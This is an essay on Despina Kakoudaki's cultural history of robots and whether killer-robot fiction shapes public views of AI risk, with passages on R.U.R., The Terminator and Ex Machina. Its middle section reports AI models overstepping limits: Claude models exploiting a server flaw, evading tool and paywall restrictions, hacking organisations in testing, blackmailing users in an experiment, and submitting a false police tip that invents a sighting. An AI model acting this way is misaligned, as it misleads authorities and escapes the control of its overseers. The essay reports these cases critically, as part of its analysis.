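# Despina Kakoudaki's robot scholarship and the public picture of AI risk

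## Kakoudaki's account of the robot story, with R.U.R. as the example

Despina Kakoudaki is an associate professor of literature at American University in Washington, DC, and works on film, science fiction and the history of technology. Her book *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014) is a cultural history of robots, androids, cyborgs and automata, from ancient myth to recent cinema. Such stories supply much of the imagery people use to picture artificial intelligence (AI), including the harm it might do, so her work has some indirect bearing on AI risk. Kakoudaki (2020) lists no publications on AI safety in her curriculum vitae, and any lesson about AI risk drawn from her work is the reader's own inference.

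Kakoudaki studied in Athens, earned a doctorate in comparative literature at Berkeley in 2000, and taught at Harvard before moving to American University in 2007. The university's *Department of Literature Faculty* page lists her as director of the Humanities Lab. She has written about artificial bodies since 2000, beginning with an essay on pin-ups and cyborgs, and she lectured repeatedly on robots and slavery between 2011 and 2018.

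Kakoudaki uses the book's central term, "artificial person", for an imaginary being, roughly human in form, that someone has made and that is alive or can come to life. It need not be a machine. The term covers Pandora, the golem of Jewish legend (a figure that a rabbi brings to life by incantation), Frankenstein's creature and the replicants of *Blade Runner*. It excludes the welding arm in a car factory, which is real and which nobody expects to come to life.

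### Four recurring elements

Artificial people usually arrive in the world as adults, without sex, mothers or families. In what Kakoudaki calls the animating scene, something happens to a lifeless body, and an eye opens or a limb jerks. Unlike conception and pregnancy, which go on out of sight for months, this artificial birth is over in an instant and everyone present can watch. An early example is Pandora, whom the gods in the Greek myth make fully grown and then give abilities one at a time, including beauty and weaving. In a radio interview, The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Guest Host* (2014), Kakoudaki gave a reason why the scene is so useful to storytellers. A soul has no appearance, and electricity was nearly as hard to depict at the start of the nineteenth century, so writers show either one through its effect on a body.

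The first picture in *Anatomy of a Robot* is a still from the film *Westworld* (1973), in which a technician works on the circuits in a robot gunslinger's head while the robot's detached face lies on its chest. A mechanical body like this can be taken apart and replaced, and it does not bleed. Kakoudaki sees this body as a fantasy of control, and thinks that audiences envy it as well as fear it. She says in American University's *We, Robot* (2014) of Data, the seemingly emotionless android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, that "sometimes we wish we did not feel emotion, either."

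Storytellers also tend to make artificial people into slaves, a figure Kakoudaki calls the mechanical slave. She discusses at length Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), which he wrote more or less to mark the United States bicentennial. A robot called Andrew goes to court repeatedly and wins, one at a time, the rights to wear clothes, have money and alter his own body. He invents artificial organs, which help human patients and also make his own body more human. He gets the title of man only when he accepts death, though he could have lived on indefinitely. Kakoudaki sees the history of civil rights in the court cases, but she points out that the legal victories are not enough. Andrew has to acquire a human body and a human death before anyone fully recognises him, so an older, more intuitive test underlies the legal one.

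Kakoudaki uses the term "existential cyborg" for artificiality as a way of asking what it is to be human. In Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a couple whose son is in a coma take in a robot boy, and when the son wakes up they abandon the robot in a forest. In Kakoudaki's reading, the parents wanted a child and were not particular about which, and the robot's fate shows how precarious the real boy's place had been. The more obvious reading is that they can tell a real child from a fake one.

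Kakoudaki thinks such stories work by simplifying. It is much easier to tell a robot that it isn't human because it has no sense of humour than to tell a person that a sense of humour is what makes them human. In philosophical terms, robot stories give necessary conditions for being human but seldom a sufficient one. The condition they choose also changes over time. Enlightenment philosophers thought reason set humans apart, and twentieth-century writers then filled their fiction with robots that have only reason, which is never enough to make them human. In 2014 Kakoudaki expected smart cars and smart houses to shift the condition again, towards having an organic body.

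### Old, repetitive and unreal

Kakoudaki starts from the claims that the tradition of stories about artificial people is centuries old, that its stereotypes are what scholars have to explain, and that artificial people have cultural power because they are unreal.

Kakoudaki bases her case that the robot story is very old on the animating scene, in which a made body comes to life. Long before anyone wrote about robots, people explained human origins with stories in which a god shapes a body and then gives it life. On her account, stories of artificial people follow the same sequence, with lightning or a laboratory in place of the god.

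Her interest in stereotypes is less usual, since critics like originality and robot fiction has little of it. Kakoudaki says the repetition was part of what drew her to the subject, because it is odd that a figure that stands for the future is so old and has changed so little. Her best evidence is what film-makers do with cloning. A real clone would begin as a cell, and somebody would have to carry it, give birth to it and bring it up. In *The Island* (2005), however, the clones are a stock of adult bodies kept for surgeons to harvest their organs. The film-makers could have drawn on the science but followed the convention instead, which would be hard to understand if robot stories were mainly extrapolations from current technology.

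That leads to the claim that matters most for AI, that robots hold people's attention because they are imaginary and not because engineers are about to build them. One may call this the unreality thesis. Kakoudaki disagrees here with an influential group of theorists. Donna Haraway argued in "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) that people in technological societies had already become hybrids of organism and machine. N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), traced how cybernetics taught people to think of themselves as patterns of information that only happen to sit in bodies, and the past tense in her title is deliberate. Both describe the cyborg or the posthuman as a present condition, whereas Kakoudaki thinks it belongs to fiction first and that a scholar who treats it as a fact about the present will miss what the fiction is doing.

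Kakoudaki grants that real technology gets into the stories. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, do things computers might plausibly do, such as running a spacecraft or sorting email. She thinks the stories exaggerate when they turn these machines into characters. Each has a voice with a gender and an emotional register, neither of which an efficient program for sorting email would need.

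Part of Kakoudaki's thesis is true by definition, since an artificial person is imaginary by her own account of the term. The rest is a claim about the source of the figure's appeal. The age of the tradition is good evidence that its shape owes little to engineering, but weaker evidence about why a particular audience cares at a particular date. Someone who talks to a computer every day may well watch *Her* differently from someone who saw it in 2013, even though the story has not changed. Kakoudaki warns against reading each robot story only as a product of its period, but her treatment of *R.U.R.*, the play that gave robots their name, depends heavily on the period in which it was written.

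### Čapek's play

The Czech writer Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.* in 1920, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it the following year. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company with a factory on a remote island. Old Rossum discovered a substance that behaves like living matter and tried to make a man out of it. Young Rossum, an engineer, left out whatever a worker does not need, such as the capacity to feel joy or play the violin, and turned the result into a product. The Robots (Čapek gave them a capital letter) are made of flesh. They look like people, move stiffly and cost little.

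Helena Glory comes to the island on behalf of a league that wants to free the Robots. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells her that Robot labour will soon end poverty and toil, and persuades her to marry him. Ten years later people have stopped working and having children, and governments have bought Robots as soldiers. Helena has talked Dr Gall, one of the company's scientists, into making some of the Robots more like human beings, and the Robots rise against their owners all over the world. Helena burns the manuscript that explains how to make Robots, not knowing that it is the only thing the directors have to bargain with. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

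The Robots then discover that they cannot reproduce. A 2024 review of a new edition, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them begging Alquist for the secret of life, which he does not have. He later finds that two Robots have fallen in love and that each will die to save the other, and he sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

Čapek credited his brother Josef, a painter, with the word "robot". *Robota* is Czech for the forced labour that serfs performed, and The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* traces it to a Slavic root meaning "slave", so the idea of the mechanical slave is already in the name. The play has the other elements too. Domin tells Helena that childhood is, technically speaking, a waste of time, and his factory produces adults. Young Rossum's simplified anatomy is a mechanical body in everything except material,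 and the final act is about whether two manufactured creatures have become human.

Kakoudaki reads the revolt as an allegory of industrial workers and soldiers, the two groups that early twentieth-century societies had treated most like equipment. In Gizmodo's *A Brief History Of The First Robots To Appear In Fiction*, she attributes the play's immediate, worldwide success to timing. Criticism of industry and capitalism had been building since the 1900s, the First World War had just ended, and many of Čapek's Robots serve in mechanical armies. Other writers immediately began using robots to complain about modern life. In Stephen Leacock's sketch "The Iron Man and the Tin Woman" (1929), robots play golf, attend meetings and propose marriage on their owners' behalf. During the same years, people came to picture robots as metal rather than flesh, and by the 1930s the robot was a symbol of machines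 that take people's jobs.

This is consistent with the unreality thesis, even though the real world of 1920 explains a great deal here. The audience did not expect ever to meet a Robot, but they had met factory hands and conscripts, and may have been one or the other. On Kakoudaki's reading, the Robot could stand for such people so easily because there were no actual Robots.

Čapek's comments support this in part. He described old Rossum as driven by a foolish wish to prove God unnecessary, and young Rossum as the modern scientist, who had no metaphysical worries and only wanted to manufacture. Both men are types from the history of science and industry, not predictions. But Čapek also told the London *Saturday Review* that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", which he called "the comedy of science" (reprinted in Popular Science's *The first ‘robots’ were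 made of flesh and bone*). Readers who know present-day arguments about AI will recognize them in that sentence, and sympathy with workers does not fully explain the fear of losing control of an invention.

But the machines Čapek had seen escape control were those of mass production and of the First World War, with its chemical weapons. He objected when others took the idea of rebellious machines literally. In a Czech newspaper in 1935, he rejected with horror the notion that metal contraptions could ever come to life, love or rebel. His worry about control was sincere, and he used the living machine to dramatize it. That puts him fairly close to Kakoudaki, though he emphasizes runaway technology more than she does.

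Recent producers have taken the play more literally. In July 2026 the theatre company Headlong staged *Robota*, Ella Road's reworking of *R.U.R.*, at the Schwarzman Centre in Oxford. The centre's advertising said that Čapek had imagined "a world of AI and rebellion" in 1920. Somerville College says Road uses his text to ask about big tech and about algorithms that govern even people's relationships. Pignatelli (2026), in *ROBOTA at Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*, called the production "a spectacle with much promise".

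Čapek's Robots contain no computers, and researchers did not coin the term "artificial intelligence" until the 1950s. Kakoudaki said that once audiences in the 1920s had the Robot, they could look back and recognise the golem, the Tin Man of Oz and eighteenth-century automata as its forerunners. Similarly, though this extension is not hers, people now see the Robots as early AIs because working AI exists.

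### Workers or slaves

Kakoudaki reads the robot story as an allegory of both factory labor and slavery, though the two are not quite the same. On the radio she said that the idea of a robotic slave is always a return to the traumas of historical slavery and its lasting effects. She distinguished ancient slavery, which people entered through war or debt and could leave, from the hereditary and racist slavery of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. The robot uprising draws on the later kind, and it gave twentieth-century audiences a racial revolt in disguise. The Cold War, which also divided the world into us and them, kept the plot going for decades longer.

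By 2014 Kakoudaki thought the robot uprising plot was losing energy. In the remade *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009), humans and the robotic Cylons begin as mortal enemies but end up forming alliances, having children together and settling a planet. In 2026 a theatre chose *R.U.R.* as its first full-scale production, so the uprising plot is still being staged, though one play is weak evidence of a trend.

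Asimov and Čapek show only what writers did, but the historian Dustin Abnet, in *The American Robot*, describes a company doing something similar on purpose. Between 1927 and 1939, the electrical firm Westinghouse built six mechanical men and women, including a black robot named Rastus, and exhibited them to well-off white families with robotic slavery as the message. Westinghouse meant its customers to notice the resemblance to slaves. This is some of the best support available for Kakoudaki's claim, at least for the United States, because it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a novel.

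Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* parallels Kakoudaki's work. It appeared in 2020 in *AI Narratives*, a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence collection on the history of stories about intelligent machines. Dihal begins with the dream of a life of ease, which a few people have achieved by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines that supply only muscle power may offer that ease without the exploitation, but Dihal argues that giving machines mental faculties raises ethical questions that giving them strength does not. Human slaves were right to rebel, and intelligent machines might be too. She develops this argument through *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016), and compares the fictional uprisings with the long history of slave revolts.

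The two scholars agree on the history but draw different conclusions from it. Kakoudaki treats robots as a means of thinking about human beings, and we can't infer from her argument how to treat a machine. Dihal also wants to shed light on human servitude, but she argues that if machines have minds of the relevant kind, their revolt could be just. Literary history can't settle whether they have such minds. Kwakkel, in a student thesis at Leiden University, gives a reason not to let the machines' owners decide. The human characters in *Westworld* describe the robot hosts as unfeeling so that they can go on exploiting them, much as defenders of slavery spread the idea that black people felt less pain.

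Kakoudaki also points out that no human being has ever been created as a programmable slave. This complicates the analogy, because slaveholders had to break or coerce people who wanted to be free, whereas a manufacturer might build a machine that wants to serve. Kakoudaki takes the difference to show that the fantasy is of a slave whom nobody could ever emancipate. Slave revolts were so plainly just because slaves were held against their will, and a real machine of this type would not be. Whether that would make the machine's position better or worse is a hard question, and neither the slave revolts nor *R.U.R.* supplies a precedent.

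### What reviewers objected to

*Science Fiction Studies*, the main academic journal in the field, reviewed *Anatomy of a Robot* in *Books in Review* (2015) under the heading "Historicizing the Human". The reviewer called the book engaging and thought the dismantled gunslinger from *Westworld* was a fitting opening for a book about insides and outsides.

Geoff Willmetts was less persuaded in his SFcrowsnest review, *Anatomy Of A Robot by Despina Kakoudaki (book review)*. He complains that Frankenstein wanted to make new life out of old and had no interest in robots, and that including the golem was "pushing it". He didn't see black labour in Asimov's robots when he first read the stories, since none of the robots mentioned rights. He also objects to Kakoudaki's difficult vocabulary.

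Kakoudaki's category includes figures made of clay, corpses and circuitry, so it may be too broad to explain anything. Her reply, in effect, is that she classifies scenes rather than materials. She argues that the artificial birth keeps the same structure across these stories and that this consistency needs a theory. She doesn't claim that Mary Shelley copied the golem or that Čapek copied Shelley. She also uses "robot" in a narrower sense, telling Gizmodo that robots as we know them start in the 1920s and that the older figures are relatives that feel like precursors.

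This seems right for the birth scene but less convincing for the rest of the scheme, because the four elements do not always appear together. Pandora is not a slave, and Victor Frankenstein does not build his creature to work. The idea of the mechanical slave does predate the factory. Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives / Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal e Sarah Dillon* quotes the medievalist E. R. Truitt, who finds that the wish for artificial slaves was as strong in the Middle Ages as it is today. Still, the stories most resemble each other at the moment of coming to life, which Kakoudaki examines most closely.

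Willmetts is right that Asimov's robots don't ask for rights, but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Their silence doesn't count against the parallel with slavery if the appeal of a robot servant is precisely that it will never ask. This reply risks making the thesis very hard to refute, because a critic can then count both protest and silence as evidence of slavery. Westinghouse's exhibitions help more with this problem than further close reading would.

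At the end of his review, Willmetts considers real machines and writes that people are unlikely to give independence to an artificial being more powerful than themselves, because science fiction has warned them that it would find its creators unnecessary. He still reads these stories as warnings about machines, although the book he is reviewing argues at length that they are about people.

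## The Terminator: do killer-robot films mislead people about AI risk?

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is the film that best fits Willmetts's idea of a warning. Skynet, a military computer network, has started a nuclear war and is exterminating the survivors. It sends a cyborg, the T-800, back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the resistance reprograms another T-800 and sends it to protect her son John. The Terminator is among the best-known fictional machines. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* reports that when the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked people aged 16 and over which artificially intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics, 76% named the Terminator.

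Kakoudaki talked about both films in her 2014 interview with American University. Her book contrasts the T-800, a machine inside what looks like a man, with Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, who is a man inside a machine. Early in the first film the audience watches behaviour that is "abusive and horrible and murderous", and only later learns that a machine was responsible. Men are cruel too, so the audience can't tell from the cruelty that the T-800 is a machine. Kakoudaki says of these acts that "for a while, they look like human behaviors".

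The second T-800 picks up slang from John, including "Hasta la vista, baby". Kakoudaki writes that it seems to be "learning, evolving, choosing, and changing its programming", and to be properly thinking at last. She uses "seems" to describe an effect on the audience, and makes no claim about what a machine could do.

None of this is about AI risk. Kakoudaki avoids predicting where humanity is heading. She also warns against reading a robot story only as a product of its time, and that warning applies to *The Terminator*, which is full of Cold War missiles. So it would be unfair to cite her for or against the film as a forecast. Other people have argued about whether such films mislead the public, though they mean different things by "mislead".

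### Too much fear, or the wrong fear

Some critics think the films make people too afraid. Ed Finn, who studies science fiction and technology at Arizona State University, argued in the New York Times that people worry too much about rogue machines. He called the killer-robot story "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how such systems should work. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan calls the fear that superintelligent machines will wipe out humanity irrational and traces it to fiction. She thinks believers in the AI industry cannot admit the damage it does to society and the environment, and have displaced that damage on to imaginary machines.

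Other critics complain that the films make people fear the wrong thing, or make a real danger look silly. A machine doesn't need malice, a body or consciousness to do great harm. A capable system might do it just by pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction, warns that AIs could "optimise flawed objectives", drift from their original goals and resist shutdown. Someone who pictures AI risk as a metal skeleton with a rifle may dismiss these dangers because no such robots exist.

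The science fiction scholar Jerry Määttä comes close to this second complaint. In *A Conversation on AI, Science Fiction, and Work* (Määttä, Bodén and Godhe, 2021), he says that plenty of news coverage of AI carries pictures of the Terminator, which AI researchers dislike as simplified and sensational. He sees a risk that the threats people know from fiction "are not the actual questions that matter". In MediaCat's *AI and The Human Narrative*, the anthropologist Beth Singler objects to newspapers that put the same pictures beside quite banal advances.

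These critics disagree about what people should worry about instead. Määttä's example is how to program ethical parameters. Singler points to the algorithm that lowered British students' predicted grades during the pandemic if their schools had done badly in the past. In their 2019 paper *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal fear that images of gun-toting robots will draw attention away from algorithmic bias. A campaigner against extinction risk could agree with all their criticism of the images and still think they have missed the main danger.

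A small dispute in 2025 shows how calling a risk "sci-fi" can belittle it. Emma Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, announced a study by saying that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, accepted her finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". That criticism seems fair, because Hoes had taken the idea of extinction seriously enough to run experiments on it, and her phrase encourages readers to treat it as fiction like *The Terminator*.

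If Finn's complaint is right, people should calm down, whereas the second complaint implies that they should worry about something else, and perhaps worry more. Both could be true of different viewers, and Finn has since worked on a version of the second. For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) interviewed technologists and writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works to address the gap between the killer-robot trope and the realistic near future of AI.

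### A false tip to the police

The film can be compared with a recent real case. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from the AI company Anthropic (October 2026), describes four groups of unintended actions by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

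Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot complete its task "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

The best-known incident took place on 18 July. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although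 the page contained no description. Anthropic told the police more than eleven weeks later, and they found the tip in the site's spam.

Very little of this looks like *The Terminator*. There was no robot and no intended victim, and nobody noticed for weeks. Määttä remarks that a story might suffer if it detailed how ethical parameters are programmed, and a film about a web form in a spam folder would suffer for the same reason.

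The film explains why its machines are dangerous better than its critics allow. Kyle Reese, the soldier who comes back to protect Sarah, tells her that the T-800 feels no pity, remorse or fear and "absolutely will not stop", which describes persistence rather than hatred. Any malice in the story belongs to Skynet, but in the second film's account even Skynet launches its missiles after its operators try to switch it off. Resistance to shutdown is on the Center for AI Safety's list. Most viewers, however, probably remember the skeleton better than these details.

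The incidents are weak evidence about catastrophe. Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It has an interest in saying so, but the false tip did end up in a spam folder. The July report was about models that hacked into three other organisations during testing. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes an expert named Gan, who says that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the means "should not be surprised" by actions that satisfy the goal in unintended ways. The false tip fits his description better than it fits "persistence", because nothing had blocked the model and its instructions had not ruled out what it did.

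### What researchers have measured

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, came closest to testing Finn's complaint. They studied the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Its supporters call the weapons "killer robots", and its opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting Hollywood to frighten people. In a 2018 study, which they summarise in Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

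Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

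This is limited evidence against the claim that killer-robot films have frightened the general public. Young and Carpenter randomised the wording and order of the questions, but they could not randomise how many films people had seen, and keen viewers may differ from everyone else in other ways. Being reminded of a film also has a much weaker effect than watching it. If the Terminator has already shaped nearly everyone's idea of a military robot, comparing people who have just thought about it with people who haven't won't detect that. Heavy viewing also doesn't always go with suspicion, since other American surveys have linked science fiction viewing to support for AI and gene editing.

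Cave and his co-authors surveyed 1,078 people online about eight possible outcomes of AI, weighting the sample to be representative of the UK. One outcome, which they call the uprising narrative, was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. Some 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned that humans would become over-reliant on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships.

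These figures don't show where the worry came from. The survey also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 156 of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues think it's understandable that people confuse AI with robots, partly because robotics and AI overlap and partly because films usually give AI a body. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and only two of them named *The Terminator*. Six named Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title. The researchers consider these numbers too small to support conclusions, and people often can't say where they got a mental picture.

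British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the T-800, so Cave and his co-authors expected people with less education and lower incomes to be familiar with the uprising narrative. Only 38.7% of that group had heard of it, compared with 47.1% of better-off respondents, which makes it harder to blame newspaper pictures.

More recent experiments have used news headlines instead of films. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms such as discrimination,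 or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present harms, whichever headlines they had read.

At least for ordinary readers, that counts against Heffernan's claim that fear of rogue machines distracts from real problems. But she mainly criticizes the industry and its funders, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Applying their results to films also takes some guesswork. Unlike headlines, films like The Terminator are presented as fiction, but they last two hours and have stars like Arnold Schwarzenegger.

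Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also tested messages. They argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners should have had an easier time if decades of killer-robot films had left the public close to panic. A King's College London survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, also covered jobs. Two-thirds of respondents wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. A survey like this can't separate the influence of films from that of the news or people's own work.

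None of these researchers showed anyone a killer-robot film. In a psychology experiment, people who watched a full-length film about a humanoid robot came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids than people who watched something else, but understanding humanoids is different from judging AI risk. The second complaint is especially hard to assess on this evidence. To test it, researchers would have to show people *The Terminator* and then ask how seriously they took a danger that didn't involve robots.

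### An old story can still be true

Heffernan's argument depends more on history than on surveys. She begins with Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its characters debate whether machines are evolving, then destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later said he meant the debate as an example of a "specious misuse of analogy". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machines might one day take control, and mentioned *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his former colleague Irving John Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Heffernan concludes that the idea of AI as an existential risk comes from people who read fiction literally, and that the fear is therefore irrational.

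The history is interesting, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing argues that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and he brings in Butler only after that, to illustrate the outcome. Turing's reasons may be bad, but critics still have to answer them. Even if he had taken the whole idea from a joke he didn't get, it could still be correct, just as floods are a real danger even though people have told stories about them since ancient times.

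Kakoudaki's unreality thesis is about the appeal of stories. It does not support Heffernan's argument, because a fear can have an entertaining history and still be well founded. Nor does Heffernan distrust all fiction. She praises *R.U.R.* for exposing what is wrong with automation for profit, and the play's age does not refute her point.

The age of a story has some use as evidence. It can explain why a fear comes easily, which is a good reason to discount how vivid the fear feels. It also weakens appeals to public opinion. If 30% of British respondents expect computers to become more powerful than people, and they grew up with stories in which this happens, their agreement is weak evidence that it will.

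A forecast also gains no support from resembling *The Terminator*, because screenwriters use machine rebellions to make good plots and would do so whether or not the danger was real. The October incidents do not confirm the film either. If they support a forecast, it is because of what the models did. However, AI models learn from text that includes such stories. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reports on Anthropic's findings about why Claude had blackmailed users in an experiment, under a headline that blames "evil" AI stories online. Such stories may therefore cause some machine behaviour to resemble fiction, even though the screenwriters did not foresee it.

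Heffernan makes a stronger point when she complains that the AI industry has offered fiction in place of evidence. Good and Turing had no capable machines to observe. By the autumn of 2026 there were documented cases of models getting round restrictions to complete a task, so the complaint has less force than it had in 2023. It still has some force, because an incident involving a web form is far from human extinction, and the steps in between rest on argument.

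### Metaphors that audiences take literally

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who writes about science fiction, argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not foresight or technology assessment. Writers make AI human-like or autonomous because the drama needs it. On this view, the T-800 has a face and a body for the same reason that animals in fables can talk, and both the viewers who are frightened by the film and those who scorn it expect the wrong thing from it. Määttä likewise says that robots in science fiction have mostly been metaphors for other things. He reads the Swedish television series *Real Humans*, in which people turn against household robots, as a story about immigration and the fear that others will take people's jobs.

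This is close to Kakoudaki's approach and is probably right about most of the films. But it describes how audiences ought to take these stories, and some people, including Willmetts, take them literally anyway. Singler worries about people who can't tell science fiction from fact. Hermann grants much of this herself. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) reflects on how archetypes from popular culture shape the general perception of AI. Heffernan also quotes her as saying that it "can be problematic" when science communicators borrow the genre's tropes to raise awareness of AI's dangers. That puts more responsibility on the editor who prints a T-800 beside a story about software than on Cameron, who never claimed his films were factual.

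A metaphor can also be about what it literally depicts. Määttä agrees that the Terminator is a crude image of the future, but he doesn't think its underlying theme is crude. In that theme, people lose control of something and find that their freedom was imaginary because something else governs the system. Factory workers in 1920 could recognise that situation, and so can people who worry about AI now.

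## Ex Machina: judging machine minds and their moral status

In fiction, robots threaten people, but people also lock robots up, sell them and switch them off. These stories raise the questions of whether a machine could have a mind and, if so, whether it would matter how people treated it. In *Unmaking People*, Kakoudaki (2018) approaches these questions by comparing Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) with Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015). She examines how people grant and withhold recognition, and the minds she discusses are all fictional.

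### Why people reject the creature

In *Frankenstein*, Victor assembles a body from parts of corpses, brings it to life and immediately recoils from it. The creature teaches himself to speak and read and looks for company. After everyone he approaches drives him away, he starts killing the people Victor loves. Popular retellings make this a warning about scientists who play God, so they ask whether Victor should have made the creature. Some scholars also focus on the maker. Terrill (2022), in *It's Promethean, Man!*, treats the story as a myth about invention. Kakoudaki instead asks why people reject the creature once he exists.

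Kakoudaki holds Shelley partly responsible for the popular reading of *Frankenstein*. In the 1818 edition Victor is arrogant and short-sighted, but he does not think of his research as an offence against God. Shelley revised the text for the 1831 edition and added an introduction, in which she called any such project an attempt "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world". By then she had seen the first stage version, *Presumption* (1823), and Kakoudaki thinks the introduction draws on it. The revisions make Victor's disgust look like a natural response to blasphemy. They also turn his guilt into regret for improper ambition, which distracts readers from what he does afterwards. He warns nobody when he learns that the creature has killed, and he lets the servant Justine hang for one of the murders.

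On this reading, the creature understands the situation better than Victor does. Victor dwells on the creature's origin, while the creature talks about isolation and abuse. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he says. Kakoudaki says the creature never thinks his artificial construction disqualifies him from human company.

That is slightly overstated. When the creature reads Victor's journal, he curses his own origin and asks why Victor made him so hideous. The novel also gives a plainer reason for his rejection than Kakoudaki allows, which is that people can't bear the look of him. De Lacey, a blind old man, talks to him kindly until the family comes home and sees him. But this scene supports her main argument, since De Lacey and his children respond differently to the same being because only the children can see him.

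### Making and unmaking people

Kakoudaki describes stories like this as a cycle of animation, in which an object becomes a person, and de-animation, in which others turn a person into an object or treat them as one. Asimov's Andrew, who wins his rights in court, goes through the first half of the cycle. *The Stepford Wives* (1975), in which mechanical copies replace the women of a suburb, shows the second half. Frankenstein's creature goes through both, because Victor brings him to life in a laboratory and then denies his personhood by casting him out.

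Animation happens only in fiction, since nobody has ever brought a statue or a stitched-together corpse to life, but de-animation has happened to millions of people under slavery and colonial rule. Kakoudaki argues that stories of animation preserve a memory of de-animation. This argument widens her earlier account of the mechanical slave to cover anyone whose rights others can take away. It also gives a political meaning to the fact that artificial people are born as adults. They are as new to the world as babies, but they get none of the protection a society owes to children, and their makers can put them to work on the first day.

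From this she concludes that defining "human" is "a political project, not an ontological one". An ontological definition would identify human beings by what they are, for example by their origin or the material of their bodies. On a political definition, to be human is to have the recognition and rights that other people confer. Kakoudaki thinks that people who exclude others usually claim to be following nature when they are making a political choice. Her model is racist theories of natural rank, and she finds the same reasoning in Victor, who treats the creature's origin as reason enough to reject him.

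This is a convincing argument against judging anyone by origin or material, but facts about what a being is still matter. Kakoudaki writes that the urgent question is how to be fair to the creature now that he is alive and "a thinking, feeling being", and whether he thinks and feels is a fact about him. If he felt nothing, Victor could not be cruel to him. Slavery was cruel for the same kind of reason, because enslaved people had the feelings that its defenders denied or played down. People grant recognition through politics, but whether a being ought to get it depends at least partly on whether it can feel.

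### Ava and Kyoko

In *Ex Machina*, Nathan, who owns a search engine company, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to his remote house to examine an android called Ava. Caleb expects a version of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Nathan instead lets Caleb see Ava, who has a woman's face and hands but whose machinery is visible through parts of her body. Caleb has to decide whether she is conscious even though he knows she is a machine.

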